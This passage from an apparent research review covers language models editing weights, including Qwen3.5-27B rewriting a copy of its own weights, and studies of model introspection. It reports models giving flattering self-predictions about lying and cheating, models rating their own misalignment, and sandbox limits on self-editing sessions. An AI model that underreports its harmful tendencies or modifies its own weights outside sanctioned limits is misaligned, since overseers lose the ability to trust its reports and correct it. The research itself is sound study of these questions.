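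Which edit scored higher depended on the token limit. At 4,096 tokens, the Astra edit scored 6.7 per cent and the 1,398-weight gradient edit scored 39.5 per cent. The gradient edit stayed ahead up to about 16,000 tokens, and the Astra edit scored higher only at the full limit of 32,768. The table gives the results at the full limit, including a combination of the Astra edit with a 139,750-weight gradient edit at half strength.

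| Edit | Answers that finished (%) | Finished answers that were correct (%) | All answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 67.8 | 76.8 | 52.1 |
| Gradient descent, 1,398 weights | 87.6 | 52.2 | 45.7 |
| Both, gradient edit at half strength | 91.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |

The middle column somewhat overstates how well the Astra edit did, because hard problems are more likely to run out of tokens and be left out of the count. The combination beat both edits overall and used about half as many tokens as the Astra edit alone. It also scored well above the unedited model with thinking off, so it seems to do more than restore what the model could already do. Syed chose half strength from three options using the test problems, which inflates the 62.2 per cent score a little. Quarter strength scored 59.8 per cent, so the advantage doesn't depend on that choice.

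### Models that process images

Small models that reason about images also get stuck in loops. In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had Astra repair the image-processing versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B. Their method addresses a statistical problem that may also have hampered the searches by Hu and colleagues. If a model answers 256 questions and gets about half right, the standard error of its score is about 3 points, so a real gain of 2 points is hard to detect. A successful repair changes the share of answers that loop by much more. When Fan and colleagues asked Astra for higher accuracy without giving it a diagnosis, most searches ended with no edit.

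In Keel, Astra first receives 512 of the model's answers and statistics on how they fail, and must reduce the failures without a significant loss of accuracy. Several searches run independently, and a program compares their edits on 1,000 questions that none of the searches used. Astra can also look at the images and test the model with blank images instead. In the smaller model, the text inside a loop no longer depended on the image.

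Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 48.2 to 56.1 per cent for the smaller model and from 65.2 to 72.3 per cent for the larger one, but the new edits account for only part of these gains. The smaller model started with the edit released by Takehi and colleagues, which had already raised its accuracy to 55.0 per cent. The larger model also used budget forcing, which interrupts the reasoning shortly before the token limit and prompts the model to answer. Budget forcing alone raised its accuracy to 71.3 per cent. However, budget forcing and the edits partly fix the same problems, and Fan and colleagues found that their edits also raised accuracy significantly on both original models without budget forcing.

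### Writing a task into the weights

Language models can often pick up a task from examples in the prompt (in-context learning). *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) examines whether an editor could make the examples unnecessary. It uses six small tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, naming a country's capital and doubling a number. Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.3 per cent without examples and 89.3 per cent with 16 in the prompt.

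Four frontier models, including Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, edited the weights using the same 16 examples. In most runs, they measured how the examples shift the hidden state at the end of the prompt and wrote that shift into the weights. The smallest edits used only a few units. An edited unit activates in response to the prompt's format and adds the shift, much as a fast weight memory returns a value when given the right key.

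Among the runs that finished, average accuracy was between 88.5 and 93.0 per cent, compared with 86.5 to 88.2 per cent for four kinds of gradient training on the same 16 examples. However, the language models doing the editing had prior knowledge of the tasks and added their own examples, some of which appeared in the hidden test. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, Astra's accuracy fell to 81.0 per cent. Counting unfinished runs lowered Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy to 80.5 per cent, also below gradient training.

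The edits were also sensitive to the prompt's format. When the prompt switched to a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for gradient training with a similarly restricted update and 89 per cent for examples in the prompt. In a separate condition where the editors knew that four formats would count, average accuracy across the formats rose from 32 to 78 per cent, but the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights.

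Gemini 4 Argon came closer to adding a new ability in one condition, where it received a description of each task and a list of inputs without answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, it wrote digit-by-digit calculations into the weights, and the edited models were right on every unseen number. The original model got only 81 to 84 per cent right, even with examples. But each edit changed about ten million weights, and in one case the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 752,686, which means it no longer worked as a language model.

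### What direct editing adds to training

Direct editing is not yet a faster substitute for gradient descent. Astra spent most of a day on a repair that Syed could largely match with a few minutes of training. An editor has knowledge that gradient descent lacks, including answers to unlabelled problems, but training can use that knowledge too. When Skianis and Likas added the editors' examples to the training data, gradient methods scored 88.2 to 90.7 per cent, matching the editors.

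Editing is most useful when someone has to work out what is wrong. Gradient descent needs a loss and examples of the desired behaviour, whereas Astra started from a vague request, identified a fault, devised texts that isolated it and found a correction that depends on what the model is writing. Training on Syed's examples did not produce that correction, but ZhiW made the edit more effective by keeping Astra's direction and training the part that sets how strongly to push along it. On present evidence, a language model is more useful for choosing what to change than for calculating how much to change it.

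## What happened when a language model edited its own weights?

Most of the editors in these experiments were much stronger than the models they edited. Fan and colleagues instead tested what they call self-rewriting, in which Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edited a copy of its own weights. The best edit raised accuracy on new mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model also repaired a copy that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

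### How a session works

At the start of a session, the model receives its own graded answers to 256 practice problems. In each turn, it writes a few sentences of explanation and takes one action. It can run Python code that reads weights, calculates with them or saves new values. It can also ask to run the copy, either to answer practice problems or to return its hidden states on texts the model chooses. A session allows 200 pieces of code and 20 runs of the copy. The program that manages the session blocks gradients and training, and rejects edits to the input and output layers.

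Unlike in the experiments by Zhang and Li, the edits affect only the copy, so they can't impair or improve the editor.

To judge an edit, the model can request a paired test, in which the copy answers the same problems with and without the edit. Both versions use the same random seeds, which control the element of chance in choosing words. For problem $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. For $m$ problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

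$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_i (d_i - \hat\delta)^2}$$

Suppose both versions answer four problems twice each, and the edit adds one correct answer on each of two problems and changes nothing on the other two. The values of $d_i$ are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the estimated gain is 25 points with a standard error of 14. Comparing the two versions on the same problems removes the noise from some problems being harder than others. Some noise remains because even the unedited model doesn't give exactly the same answers when it runs twice with the same seeds.

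People supplied much of the method, although Fan and colleagues write that the model improves itself "by its own reasoning". The instructions advise the model to look at its wrong and unfinished answers first, find the components responsible, and try changes of several strengths. Its Python session includes ready-made functions for computing the difference between two groups of hidden states and for weakening a direction in a matrix. These two operations are the main steps of Astra's edit to the small Qwen model. The editor still has to choose the texts, the layer and the strength, and recognise when an edit has failed.

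### A small change at layer 8

In its first session, the model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. About 35 per cent of its practice answers reached this limit before finishing, while nearly all the finished ones were right. One unfinished answer repeated the same four sentences until the limit, and the model found that its hidden states returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. It weakened a direction associated with the loop in five layers. This helped on ten looping problems that it had picked, but not on a broader set of thirty, so it withdrew the edit. The long answers made testing slow, and the model had used only seven of its 20 runs when its time ran out.

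For the second session, Fan and colleagues lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens, which made tests faster but also changed why answers ran out of tokens. Now 80.5 per cent of the practice answers hit the limit, all because they were too long rather than because they looped.

The model began with late layers, where the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers differed most. Most of its tests there showed that the edits did harm. It then tried layer 8, where the difference was smaller. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, and scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $u$. It then changed the two matrices through which the layer writes its output:

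$$W' = W - 0.05\,uu^\top W$$

This is the formula Astra used, with a strength of 0.05 instead of 6. A column that used to push the hidden state by 1 along $u$ now pushes it by 0.95.

The edited copy scored higher in three paired tests, by 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. The tests were not independent, because each later test reused the problems from the one before. Across the 39 different problems, the edited copy did better on 12 and worse on two. The session had also used these practice problems to find the edit.

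Fan and colleagues therefore tested the edited model on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the original limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent. Only the edited model was right on 289 answers, and only the original was right on 247. To see how easily chance could produce this gain, they ran 100,000 trials, each time randomly keeping or reversing the sign of the difference between the two models' scores on each problem. About 3.8 per cent of the trials gave a gain at least as large.

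The researchers chose this test in advance, which makes the result more credible, but it counts only gains. A test that also counted equally large losses would give a p-value of about 7.6 per cent, above the usual threshold of 5 per cent. They report no comparison with a random direction of the same strength at layer 8, so it is unclear whether the specific direction the model measured mattered.

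### Eight more sessions

Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure so that the model could test up to four edits side by side. The managing program also set aside 300 practice problems that the session could not use. Before the model submitted an edit, the program tested it on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model then chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit. The eight sessions differed only in the random seed for the model's replies.

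The model submitted three edits. In sessions 3, 4 and 7 it rejected everything it had tried, and in sessions 5 and 6 it withdrew its edit after seeing the check.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the check (points) | Gain on held-out problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | One direction reversed in the last layer (strength 5) | 6.6 | 4.0 |
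| 5 | Decay setting raised in layer 62 | 0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay setting lowered in 9 layers | 0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be luck, even with eight attempts, because the probability of each occurring by chance is below one in 100,000. The largest gain was 6.6 points, but the average was 1.4 points per session, counting a withdrawn edit as no change. Hu and colleagues found similar variation in their three mathematics searches with Astra.

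The check probably helped the model reject useless edits, although no one tested the withdrawn edits on held-out problems. It was a poor guide to the size of a gain. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check but very different results in the final test. One reason is that the check had a standard error of 1.2 points for these edits. Another is that it used the 4,096-token limit, while the final test allowed four times as many tokens.

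Fan and colleagues also report that the accuracy of the "model in use" rises over the eight sessions and never falls. Each submitted edit replaces the previous one, and accuracy goes from 57.8 to 61.3 to 63.8 per cent. However, every session started from the original weights, so the edit in session 8 did not build on the one in session 2. Accuracy rose because the three edits happened to come in order from worst to best, which three unrelated edits would do one time in six. If session 8 had come first, a worse edit would have replaced its edit.

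### What the bias does

Session 8's edit is simple enough to write in a line or two of code. Three quarters of Qwen3.5-27B's layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, and the time-step bias $b$ is one of the learned numbers that determine their retention factor $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_t = \exp\!\big(-e^{A}\,\ln(1 + e^{a_t + b})\big)$$

The layer computes $a_t$ from its input, and $A$ is another learned number. If $e^A$ is 0.05 and $a_t + b$ is 0, then $\alpha_t$ is about 0.966, and the layer still holds 33 per cent of a stored value after 32 tokens, provided it hasn't overwritten any of it. Raising $b$ by 0.5 lowers $\alpha_t$ to about 0.952, which leaves 21 per cent after 32 tokens. The edited model therefore forgets faster. The model's explanation for the edit was that faster forgetting would stop long reasoning from getting stuck.

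That explanation is plausible, but evidence from a smaller model gives some reason for caution. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself. Several of their best edits lowered $A$ in the first layer, which makes that layer forget more slowly, and these edits also helped answers to finish. Both explanations could be right, since the models and layers differ. Alternatively, many disturbances to forgetting may be able to interrupt reasoning that would otherwise run on.

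### Finishing more answers

As accuracy rose, the share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6 per cent to 28.8 per cent after session 2's edit and 26.1 per cent after session 8's. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so accuracy on finished answers is overall accuracy divided by the share of answers that were finished.

| Weights | Answers that finished (%) | Finished answers that were correct (%) | All answers correct (%) |
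|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4 | 86 | 57.2 |
| Session 2 | 71.2 | 86 | 61.3 |
| Session 8 | 73.9 | 86 | 63.8 |

Finished answers were no more accurate after either edit. The additional finished answers probably came from harder problems, so reasoning could have improved slightly without raising accuracy, but the figures can be explained without any such improvement.

Finishing answers is still useful, and the edited model gets more right within the same token limit. But there are simpler ways to make a model finish. A higher limit might have been enough for most of the original model's unfinished answers, since only 5.6 per cent of all its answers were loops. Budget forcing is another option, which the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a built-in feature of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

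Comparing the weight edit with budget forcing would show how much the edit adds. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) made this comparison for Qwen3.5-0.8B on questions about videos. Astra's edit raised the score by 4.55 points over the model with thinking switched off, but did not differ significantly from budget forcing. Fan and colleagues report no such comparison for the 27B model.

### Repairing a damaged copy

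An edit can fail because the editor is unskilled or because the model has no fault that an edit could fix. To rule out the second explanation, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's normal values. The copy then solved none of its practice problems. The researchers told the model only that some values were corrupted, as might happen in a hardware fault.

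The model first identified the early layers as the likely source of the problem, because the hidden states grew sharply as they passed through the network. Its first edits failed. It then calculated the ratio of the largest to the median absolute weight in each of more than a hundred output matrices. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and no more than 162 for any other. The model identified the right matrix but also concluded that corruption had spread through nearly all the layers.

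To repair the damage, the model used a rule called clipping, which sets a limit of 15 times the median weight and reduces any larger weight to that limit. This cut the largest weight in the damaged matrix from 10.1 to 0.108. The model also applied the rule to 19 healthy matrices in the early layers.

| Version of the model | Held-out problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5 |
| Damaged | 0.0 |
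| All 20 matrices clipped | 33.0 |
| Only the damaged matrix clipped | 55.0 |
| Only the 19 healthy matrices clipped | 0.5 |

The model therefore diagnosed the problem better than it repaired it. Clipping the matrix it had named restored almost all of the lost accuracy, while clipping the others lowered accuracy by 22 points.

The repair limited the damage but did not recover the original values. The eight rows were still about ten times too large overall, and as unrelated to the originals as the noise had been. Setting them to zero would have brought them about ten times closer to the originals, but Fan and colleagues do not report trying this.

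This fault was also easy to find, since a few lines of code that rank matrices by their largest weight would locate it. Noise 20 or 60 times the normal spread had hardly affected the model's accuracy, so the researchers used noise strong enough to break the model, which made the damaged matrix stand out. The experiment shows that the model can choose and carry out a suitable test, but real faults may be spread over many weights of ordinary size.

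The undamaged model did all the thinking in the repair. The damaged copy could not have repaired itself, because it lost the numbers in the problems it read and produced mostly broken text. Fan and colleagues compare the copy to an injured animal that recovers, but it was more like a patient treated by a doctor.

The model does not appear to have restored the weights from a clean copy, although nothing stopped its code from opening other files. Fan and colleagues checked all 233 pieces of code from the repair sessions and found none that read anything outside the working folder. After the repair, no weight in the eight rows matched its original value, which also suggests that the model didn't copy them.

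### From text to images

Qwen3.5-27B also accepts images, and the researchers tested the same repair on 600 problems from six image benchmarks. The model had found this repair using only mathematics problems in text. Accuracy on the image problems rose from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the undamaged model. On ScreenSpot-v2, where a model must click the right item on a screen, it rose from 0 to 89 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the undamaged model.

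The transfer is good evidence that the repair dealt with the fault itself rather than just suiting the practice problems. The model need not have learned anything about images, because text and images pass through the same layer 30, so repairing a fault there helps with both.

### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. The table includes only sessions with the 16,384-token limit, which all four sizes shared.

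| Model | Code that failed (%) | Edit of its own weights | Damaged copy after its repair (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90 | none | 0 (no edit) |
| 4B | 12 | withdrawn | 0 |
| 9B | 37 | accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0 | 0 |
| 27B | 25 | withdrawn | 33 |

The code percentages come from the sessions on the models' own weights. The 2B model never ran itself, and wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model made 17 paired tests of its edits. In each test, the original solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model still kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and lists of weights, and it withdrew the edits only at the end.

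The 9B model mostly added random noise. It tested its edits on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal a loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that garbled every answer. In its repair session, its code printed the spread of values in the damaged matrix, which was about eight times that of any other matrix, but the model did not comment on this and never named the matrix.

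Fan and colleagues conclude from these sessions that self-rewriting "emerges with scale". The repair results are the best evidence for this, because models of every size had the same task and only the 27B model succeeded. But each size had only one repair session, and results can vary a lot between sessions.

The evidence about self-improvement is weaker. No model improved itself at the token limit that all sizes shared. The 27B model did so only with the shorter limit, and it had many more attempts than the others. A fairer comparison would give every size several sessions with the 4,096-token limit and the check before submission. That check might well have led the 9B model to withdraw its edit.

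Ling and colleagues show that a much smaller model can improve itself with a simpler interface. Their Qwen3.5-0.8B chooses a matrix from a list, sees some statistics and values, and fills in a form that specifies which weights to change and how. A program tests each edit on practice problems and keeps it if the score improves. The best run that started from the original weights raised accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 11.8 to 61.0 per cent. Six runs chosen before the search gained 24.7 points on average. Before the edits, the model rarely finished its answers, so it had a lot to gain. The smaller models in the study by Fan and colleagues apparently lacked the ability to run an experiment and act on the results. Ling and colleagues leave that work largely to the program.

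### Search or understanding?

Ahmed warns that a search can find edits that raise a score even if the editor doesn't understand the network. Ling and colleagues tested for this by replacing their editor with a program that proposed random edits, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for keeping edits. On GSM8K, the best model from random search scored 32.8 per cent, and the best self-edited model from the matching runs scored 31.9 per cent. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3 per cent, while random search found no improvement. With about 70 per cent more attempts, random search reached 13.6 per cent.

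The editor's proposals were therefore somewhat better than chance on one benchmark, but they showed little sign of understanding. When the matrices were listed in layer order, 62 per cent of its edits were to the first layer. The explanation for its most successful proposal was that the edit undid an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but the edit multiplied by almost the same number again. The explanation for another edit was "The cost of one chair is \$11", copied from an answer to a practice problem.

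Qwen3.5-27B worked much more deliberately. It compared finished answers with unfinished ones, calculated directions from measurements, and abandoned ideas that failed. It also used a calculation to identify the damaged matrix, which random edits would be unlikely to single out among so many.

It is less clear that the model's gains from editing its own weights came from understanding. Even a stronger editor's reasoned edit can do no better than a random one. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra examined a model's failures in spatial reasoning and reinforced a direction that separated early from late stages of its failed attempts. The model solved 96 of 328 problems with this edit, 93 with a random change of the same size, and 103 with neither change.

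A random-search control for the 27B model would need the same number of runs, the same check and the same kinds of edit, including uniform changes to the biases. If random search found gains of 4 to 6 points about as often as the model did, the model's gains would be due mainly to the testing procedure.

### Self-knowledge or engineering?

Even if the model understood what it was doing, it may not have used any information that another model would lack. During a session, it learned about the copy only from graded answers, code and the runs it requested, all of which another model could have received. The model was told that the weights were its own, but none of the recorded steps depended on this.

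The sessions also provide evidence against the model having special insight into its own weights. It looked in the wrong layers both when it edited its own weights and when it repaired the damaged copy, and it changed course only after measurements showed the error. Its submitted edits also had little in common. One weakened a direction at layer 8, another acted on the last layer, and two raised biases by different amounts in different sets of layers. The weights were the same each time, so if the model had direct knowledge of why its answers ran on, its edits should have been similar more often.

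Editing another model's weights can produce large gains. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 6.7 per cent to between 51.4 and 58.1 per cent, depending on how many runs Claude could request. But Claude is a much stronger model, and it was repairing a model with a much worse fault, so the result leaves open whether an editor does better when the weights are its own.

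To test whether a model has privileged knowledge of its own weights, an experiment could have two models of similar ability, A and B, each edit both models with the same tools and limits. Suppose A's edits raise its own score by 6 points and B's by 4, while B's edits raise A's score by 5 points and its own by 3. A's self-edit produces the largest gain, but only because A is the better editor by 1 point and its weights are easier to improve by 2. The two self-edits add up to 9 points, and so do the two edits of the other model, so the models are no better at editing themselves than each other. If A had raised B's score by only 2 points, and B had raised A's by only 3, the self-edits would be 2 points better on average, which would suggest privileged knowledge.

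Each of the four combinations would need many sessions, because Qwen3.5-27B went from making no edit to gaining 6.6 points when only the random seed changed. The experimenters should also tell every editor the same thing about whose weights it is editing, or tell them all nothing, so that the wording of the instructions can't cause a difference.

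## Does access to its own weights give a network a self-model?

In the robotics paper *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) define self-modelling as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics. A robot with such a model can predict where a command would move its arm before sending the command to its motors. They found that the advantage over learning without a self-model grew with the number of ways a robot could move. Self-models in robotics have little to do with weights, and even an accurate list of a robot's parts would not be a self-model in this sense.

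### A list, a forecast and an explanation

A neural network's "self-model" could mean a copy of its weights, predictions of its behaviour, or knowledge of the internal causes of that behaviour. The four-weight network described at the start shows that each can occur without the others.

Someone could recite the network's weights, 2, −1, 3 and 0.5, without knowing what it returns for any input. An observer may notice that the output is 0.5 for all inputs up to one half, and then rises by 6 for every 1 added to the input. This rule correctly predicts an output of 9.5 for an input of 2, but it doesn't reveal the weights, because 3, −1.5, 2 and 0.5 would produce the same outputs. An engineer may know that small inputs have no effect because they leave the hidden unit at zero, without knowing any of the weights or outputs.

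The only information a neural quine has about itself is a list of its weights. Even a perfect quine that also classified digits could output every weight without predicting how it would label a picture of a shoe. Someone would have to run the network on the picture to find out.

### Does copying involve introspection?

Chang and Lipson suggest a closer connection. Among their reasons for building quines, they ask whether a network can learn a good representation of itself, and they write that "Self-replication involves a degree of introspection and self-awareness". They don't set out an argument for this, but it would need premises like these:

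1. A network that outputs its own weights correctly must contain information about them.
2. That information is a representation of the network.
3. A network that uses a representation of itself to describe itself is introspecting.

The first premise holds for Chang and Lipson's quine, whose outputs come from its trained weights, but it is a weak claim.

The second is harder to accept. The same network could learn to output a different network's weights, or 20,100 random numbers, and its calculation would look much the same. The numbers describe the network only because they match its weights, and the training program, not the network, checks the match. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares introspection to reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values it uses and act on them. A quine produces such descriptions but does not act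 on them.

The third premise doesn't say how the description comes about. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) makes the premise testable by requiring that a self-description causally depend on the state it describes, so that a change in the state would change the description accordingly.

The two-weight quine with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ fails this test. It outputs $0.5a + b$ as its value for $a$, and $b$ as its value for $b$. If an experimenter raises $a$ to 2.2, the output for $a$ rises only to 2.1. If the experimenter raises $b$ to 1.2 instead, the output for $b$ is still correct, but the output for $a$ rises to 2.2 although $a$ has not changed.

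A quine that passed the test for every weight would copy any damage exactly, so its descendants could never recover from a copying error. The two-weight quine with a logistic output does recover, because its outputs change less than its weights do. Stable replication therefore needs outputs that change less than the weights, whereas introspection needs outputs that follow the weights, so the ability to replicate is no reason to expect introspection. Value-fed networks do roughly follow changes to their weights, but only because an outside program supplies the new values.

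### Predicting one's own answers

Language models normally have no access to their weights, so any self-knowledge they show must come from elsewhere. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked each model about a property of an answer it had not yet given. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u" when asked for the second character of its completion. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

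Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. More training examples did not close the gap.

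They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from another model, Claude. GPT-4o's self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent, although this training included no questions about the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with early layers working out the answer and later layers extracting the property the model was asked about. This uses the weights in the ordinary way and doesn't give the model access to their values. It would also explain the models' failures. They could not predict the length of a long answer or the name of the main character in a story they would write, which would take too many steps to simulate in one pass. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would give in to a user's doubts. Llama predicted this about itself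 with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

Even if a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model does, it may not be introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the second model may do worse simply because the two have different training data or learning tendencies. Later results are mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behaviour, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after the same training.

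Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without fine-tuning. On average, models were better than their peers at tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next answer. GPT-5.2 could also partly predict what it would decide about a moral dilemma after long reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those decisions than its immediate answers were. In a smaller model, however, asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the dilemma, which Naphade and colleagues think led to more careful analysis. If so, the request may have improved the immediate decision instead of drawing on knowledge of a future one. Naphade and colleagues tested only knowledge of what a model does, which they distinguish from knowledge of its parameters.

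### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general?

A model that has read a lot about AI could describe itself fairly well by describing a typical AI system. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine language models and nine sets of behavioural tests, on topics such as bias, cheating and lying under pressure. Predictions of a model's behaviour had to show in which situations it would behave a certain way more often. They were scored by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

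| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given only an outline of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model describes "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

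Asking a model about itself was thus no more informative than asking it about AI in general. The word "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering the predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points. Models differed considerably from one another in several of the tests, so the result can't be explained by a lack of differences to predict.

These results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. A model can work out the second character of a short answer by beginning to compute that answer. That method doesn't work for estimating how often it would lie across many long conversations, so the model has to rely on general knowledge.

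### Describing what training has changed

Fine-tuning can give a model a tendency that its general knowledge of AI would not predict. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models can sometimes describe such tendencies without training in self-description. For example, a model fine-tuned to choose risky gambles described itself as preferring risk, and one fine-tuned to write insecure code described its code as insecure. *Introspection Adapters* calls this ability unreliable.

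*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments with the smallest possible LoRA, a rank-1 change to a single layer. The models described their tendency correctly in all answers about risk, 85 per cent of answers about insecure code, and 56 to 66 per cent of answers about a game in which they had to get a user to say a secret word. Adding one fixed vector to the hidden state, without changing the weights, worked about as well.

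This suggests that a constant push towards risk could make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The answer would then depend on the real cause of the behaviour, as Lindsey's condition requires, but the model would not need any information about itself. The same could be true of the models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which rated themselves as more harmful after training that made them so, and as less harmful after corrective training.

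More complicated preferences are harder to explain in this way. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. The model was shown pairs of machines and the right choice, but not how important each feature was to Samsa. The researchers inferred the importance of each feature from the model's choices and compared it with what the model reported when asked.

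Early in training, the model's choices already fitted the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports of its preferences matched those choices only weakly (0.25). Later the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences. The early model therefore lacked self-knowledge, since it acted on preferences encoded in its weights that it could not describe accurately.

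Atkinson and colleagues then measured how much each part of the fine-tuned weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. In models that reported accurately, the two patterns of contribution had a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in models that did not. The preferences had also moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that produce descriptions could presumably use them. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers markedly improved its reports.

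This is the best evidence here that a model can report an internal cause of its behaviour. But the questions were about a character, Gregor Samsa, so the model may have learned a fact about him rather than about itself.

### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's experiments concern a model's current hidden state rather than its lasting tendencies. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject thoughts, added the direction to its hidden state, and asked whether it noticed anything. An injection may just make the model more likely to say "bread", so a trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then correctly identified the thought.

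Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply. The model normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier hidden states. The model was evidently using information about its earlier state to judge whether a word was its own.

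*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected 54 per cent of injections at its best layer and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32 per cent, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. However, the models named the right concept at most 14 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively, and three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The models could apparently detect that something was unusual without identifying it. Some of these detections are doubtful, since under one strong injection Qwen claimed in 29 per cent of replies that it felt as though it had hands.

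*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this detection works in Gemma 3 27B. Features soon after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Later, mostly separate parts of the network identify the concept. The model's default "No" seems to hide some of its ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed a direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues also raised a Qwen model's sensitivity, from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

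### How much does detection show?

Singh and colleagues also tested the models with a prompt that said they were obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into their hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this case too. Even when the models could answer "the text was manipulated", they could not distinguish the manipulated prompt from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect anything unusual, not specifically a change to their hidden states. This is a good objection to the claim that models recognise interventions, but a weaker one to the claim that they detect their own unusual states, because a model could notice such a state without knowing what caused it.

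A more serious problem is that detection may require very little. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could reliably report "my activations were altered" by checking whether a number exceeded a limit, without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such simple signals are available. They disturbed one of nine numbered sentences inside the model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's hidden state.

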